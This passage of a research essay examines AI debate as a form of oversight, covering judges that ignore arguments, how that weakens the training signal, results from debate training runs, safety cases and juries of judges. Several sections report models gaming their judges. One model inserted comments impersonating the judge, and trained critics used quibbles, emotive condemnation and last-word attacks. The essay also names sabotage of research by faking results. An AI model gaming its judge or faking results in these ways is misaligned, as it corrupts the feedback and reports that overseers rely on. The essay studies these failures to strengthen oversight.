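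In one of Elasky and colleagues' debates, the proposer's program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of zero. The critic identified this input as a failure but misreported the program's output as 0. The gpt-oss judge produced a table of test cases, but it also wrote that the program had a special rule for zero, which did not exist, and approved the program with 99% confidence. Replacing the critic's speech would show whether the correct counterexample affected the verdict.

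Ignoring both debaters can also make a judge reject a good solution. In another debate, the proposer and the critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the Qwen3.5-35B judge overruled them because of a bug that did not exist. The line that supposedly caused the bug ran only after a check that prevented the error.

Another test can identify a judge that repeats arguments without checking them. The experimenter keeps the critic's conclusion but replaces its valid counterexample with an invalid one that looks similar. A judge that checks the counterexample should become less willing to reject the solution, while one that repeats the critic will accept both versions of the argument. The judge has to be capable of checking the replacement, or the test will measure its ability rather than whether it checks.

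Accuracy alone can't reveal this failure, because a judge that copies a good critic will be as accurate as the critic. The three judges that benefited from debate scored within 3 points of their critics, which could result from either careful checking or copying. The labels from Claude Opus suggest that the judges checked, but Elasky and colleagues did not plant false counterexamples to confirm this. Critics sometimes produce false counterexamples unprompted. On the programming tasks, critics rejected correct solutions in 3.0% to 10.7% of their decisions. In one case, the critic skipped a step while tracing the code, then repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed it out.

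A judge may also respond to both sides and still be moved by the worse argument. To test for this, the experimenter can show the judge each side's argument alone and measure how much it shifts the judge's probability of choosing that side. If the false argument moves the judge as much as the true one, the debater arguing for the truth has no advantage. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B became more accurate as judges when a consultant argued for the right answer and much less accurate when it argued for the wrong one. Both judges' accuracy was steadier when they read a debate.

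A fall in accuracy does not by itself show that the worse arguments were more persuasive. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 17 of its 162 correct answers (about 10%) and corrected five of its 28 wrong ones (about 18%). Its accuracy fell mainly because it had started with many more correct answers than wrong ones.

Finally, the experimenter should present every debate in both orders, because a judge may favour an argument for its place in the transcript rather than its content. Carro and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Both judges' verdicts depended on the debate, but to a large extent on which side they read first.

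## What unused arguments mean for oversight by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed judged debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. The judge's verdict is the reward, and training makes the debaters more likely to repeat whatever won. If a judge ignores the arguments, the verdict may be wrong, and the debaters may also learn the wrong lesson or none at all.

### What has to be true

The case for training through debate rests on five premises:

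| Premise | How it could fail | What replacing an argument can show |
|---|---|---|
| A debater can point out the flaw in a wrong answer | The flaw is too hard to find or explain | Nothing |
| The opponent has a reason to do so | The debaters collude | Nothing |
| The verdict depends on the argument | The judge decides without using it | Whether the verdict changes |
| That dependence favours the truth | False arguments persuade the judge just as well | Whether true arguments move the judge further than false ones |
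| Rewarding the winner therefore trains honesty | The debaters learn to exploit the judge | How much reward a better argument earns |

All five have to hold at the same time. Finding every flaw doesn't help if the judge disregards the critic, and a judge that accepts every criticism rewards critics for inventing flaws.

### How ignored arguments weaken training

Suppose that when the judge uses the arguments, a debater wins with probability p₁ if it argues well and p₀ if it argues badly. In a fraction q of debates, chosen at random, the judge ignores the arguments, and the debater wins with probability b whatever it wrote. If a win earns 1 and a loss 0, the average reward is

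(1 − q)p₁ + qb for a good argument, and
(1 − q)p₀ + qb for a bad one.

The difference is (1 − q)(p₁ − p₀). Ignored debates shrink the reward for arguing better by the factor 1 − q.

The randomness of the verdicts does not shrink with it. A result of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so comparing n debates of each kind gives a standard error of about 1/√(2n). To detect the difference at the 5% level with 80% power, it has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which requires

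n ≈ 3.92 / [(1 − q)² (p₁ − p₀)²].

The number of debates therefore grows as 1/(1 − q)². With p₁ = 0.6, p₀ = 0.4 and b = 0.5:

| Share of debates ignored (q) | Wins with a good argument | Wins with a bad argument | Debates of each kind needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 98 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% | 392 |
| 0.95 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 39,200 |

A training algorithm has to learn from the same noisy results, even though it doesn't run significance tests. Larger updates would not help, because they amplify the noise as much as the signal.

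As long as q is below 1, good arguments still get more reward on average, so enough training could in principle find them. But other influences on the verdict may not shrink as q rises. If bold type adds 2 points to a debater's chance of winning in every debate, it has a tenth of the effect of a good argument when q is 0 and twice the effect when q is 0.95. The judge may also ignore arguments selectively. If it disregards every argument about one kind of bug, q is 1 for those bugs, and no amount of training will teach the debaters to argue well about them.

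An experimenter can't infer q from the share of verdicts that stay the same when an argument is removed, because a judge that already agrees with the argument will also keep its verdict.

The opposite danger is a judge that follows any confident argument. It never ignores the debaters, so q is 0, and it would do very well on a listening test. But a true and a false argument that sound equally confident would receive the same reward, so debaters would be rewarded only for sounding confident. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that training a model on its own verdicts has this kind of weakness, because the model's verdict on an answer it has been shown need not track whether the answer is correct.

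### What happened when researchers trained debaters

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first gains in judge accuracy from training debaters, using questions about long texts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* looked instead at the model that gives the answer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model's verdicts are used as another's reward, and reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task well.

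The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style maths problems. As "Alice", the model wrote a solution, and as "Bob", it criticised that solution. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The judge did not learn during training, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

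In the baseline, which had no Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge's verdicts continued to track the truth for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore recovered

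(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The gain of 2 points is small, but keeping it matters, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. Some of the stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. It pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but it also quibbled about wording and capital letters and claimed there were catastrophic flaws. The researchers had to limit Bob to between 50 and 150 words because, in early runs without a limit, it won almost every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed. They think this kind of judge hacking is the default unless something restricts the players.

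A further experiment suggests that the judge often failed to respond to sound arguments. Bob learned to classify solutions accurately when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A high q would produce this result. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was hard to persuade or its feedback noisy, but they did not measure how often the judge disregarded Bob.

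In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B in similar roles, with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose to a level between those reached by training on one-sided arguments and by training on correct answers. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the proposer, then denounced the solution in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. These results come from a single run of each version.

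The proposer could keep improving because training compares its solutions with one another. If a judge approves 10% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones, most correct solutions fail, but a correct one still earns 0.09 more reward on average than a wrong one. Whether the critic's behaviour matters depends on how developers use the system. The DeepMind team would deploy only Alice's first answer and accepts that Bob may lie, as long as Alice's answers become more accurate. If developers used the same debates to check finished work, the judge would reject most correct solutions.

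### Arguments that matter only in training

Removing the rebuttals barely changed the verdicts when Elasky and colleagues tested fixed models. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which discusses the same results, cautions that rebuttals may still be useful in training.

Criticism can deter flaws even if removing it would change few verdicts. Suppose a critic exposes every flaw and the judge always acts on the criticism. A proposer trained against that critic might leave flaws in only 1% of its solutions. Removing the criticism would then change at most 1% of verdicts, even though the prospect of criticism made the solutions sound. Criticism can also change a reward without changing the verdict. In the DeepMind experiment, a criticism that cut Alice's votes from eight to six would reduce its reward from 1 to 0.75 but leave it with a majority.

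Both explanations still require the judge to respond to some arguments. If criticism never changes the votes on any solution the proposer tries during training, the proposer gets the same reward as it would without a critic. An experimenter can test for deterrence by planting flawed solutions, showing them to the judge with and without the criticism, and comparing the votes rather than just the majority verdicts.

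The training results suggest that the value of a rebuttal depends on the judge. With the standard judge, Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in letting Alice reply to Bob. They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With Alice's reply, the weakened judge was about as accurate as the standard judge was without it.

It is less clear that the critic has to learn. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* by sampling many outputs and keeping those that did best with the judge. Extra rounds made the judge harder to exploit, but optimising the critic as well as the proposer added little. In the DeepMind team's early runs, by contrast, debates with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. The methods may explain the difference, since sampling can only find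 behaviour that the original model already sometimes produces, while training can gradually build new behaviour.

An opponent may also protect the judge without giving it much useful information. In image-recognition games, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* found that a fixed judge became less accurate as a lone adviser grew more capable, but not as two debaters grew more capable. Yet debate was only slightly more accurate than averaging the same judge's verdicts over random parts of the image.

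### What a safety case assumes about judges

A safety case sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The company would train the agent through debate and continue training it during use. Its developers would have to show that the agent has learned to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving mostly correct answers, that its error rate stays low during use, and that errors at that rate could not cause unacceptable harm.

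The link between playing well and being correct depends on the judges, which would be models imitating people. Buhl and colleagues assume a limit on people's systematic errors and on any that the models add. They expect random errors to average out during training. The derivation with q supports this, but a judge that randomly ignores half the debates quadruples the number of debates needed. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also separates systematic error from noise, which enough sampling can overcome.

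The difference matters for the sketch's final safeguard, which accepts a research paper only if it passes several debates. If a judge wrongly approves a bad paper 10% of the time, independently in each debate, the paper has a 0.1% chance of passing three. But if the judge always overlooks a certain kind of flaw, a paper with that flaw will pass every time.

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues suggests checking human judges with trial debates that have known answers. Swapping the arguments in those trials would also show whether correct verdicts depended on the debate. The swaps would help developers interpret training results as well. The sketch treats diminishing returns as evidence that training has settled, but with q at 0.95, rewards could level off while the debaters still argue badly.

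Oversight by debate has other gaps that have little to do with unused arguments. Developers would need evidence that the agent isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn more reward. They would also have to prevent obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem with a game in which one debater breaks its case into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report misaligned incentives after training language models to play this game, even though they designed the rewards to match the theory.

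Buhl and colleagues do not think their sketch can support a strong argument with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment more broadly for tending to justify a finished system, whereas other safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

### Juries against shared mistakes

Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. If an argument fools each of three judges 20% of the time, independently, it fools a majority

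3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

of the time. If all three have the same weakness, the figure stays at 20%. A debater trained against a jury would also look for arguments that fool several members at once.

Carro and colleagues tested juries with debaters that argued fixed positions, so their results cannot show how juries would cope with a debater searching for such arguments. Majority votes by people were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. But individuals in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so voting added only 1 to 4 points, and discussing the debate in a group added nothing.

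Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly less accurate after discussion (50.9% to 48.1%), while panels of seven different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the choice of models may not be the only cause. Requiring three copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When they didn't have to agree, copies in a correct minority gave in 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for those in a wrong minority. The researchers had assigned the judges true or false beliefs, so judges without assigned beliefs might behave differently.

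Adding copies of the same model does little to make a jury independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of identical Qwen3 judges, so seven of them count for barely more than one independent voter. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised model made 83 confident errors on cases that every language model judge also judged. The median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer in 82 of those cases, though such close agreement could also mean that some reference labels were wrong.

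### Reading messages between agents

Overseers who read agents' messages face similar problems. Suppose a coordinator writes that a backup is complete, and an executor then deletes the original files. The message may reliably predict the deletion, but the executor may already have had instructions to delete the files. If so, it would delete them even if the overseer intercepted the message, just as scrambling messages had no effect on trained agents that signalled without listening. Unless an intervention has shown that the message causes the deletion, the overseer should block the deletion itself.

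Agreement between agents needs similar care. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90% of safe actions and 30% of unsafe ones. One approval multiplies the odds that an action is safe by 3, and two independent approvals multiply them by 9. If the second reviewer reads the first one's approval and repeats it, the two approvals together multiply the odds by only 3. If the odds start even, the overseer should be 90% confident after independent approvals and 75% confident after copied ones.

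Recording each verdict before the reviewers talk prevents this copying, but it doesn't guarantee independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that language model judges share training data and methods, so even reviewers that never communicate may approve the same unsafe action.
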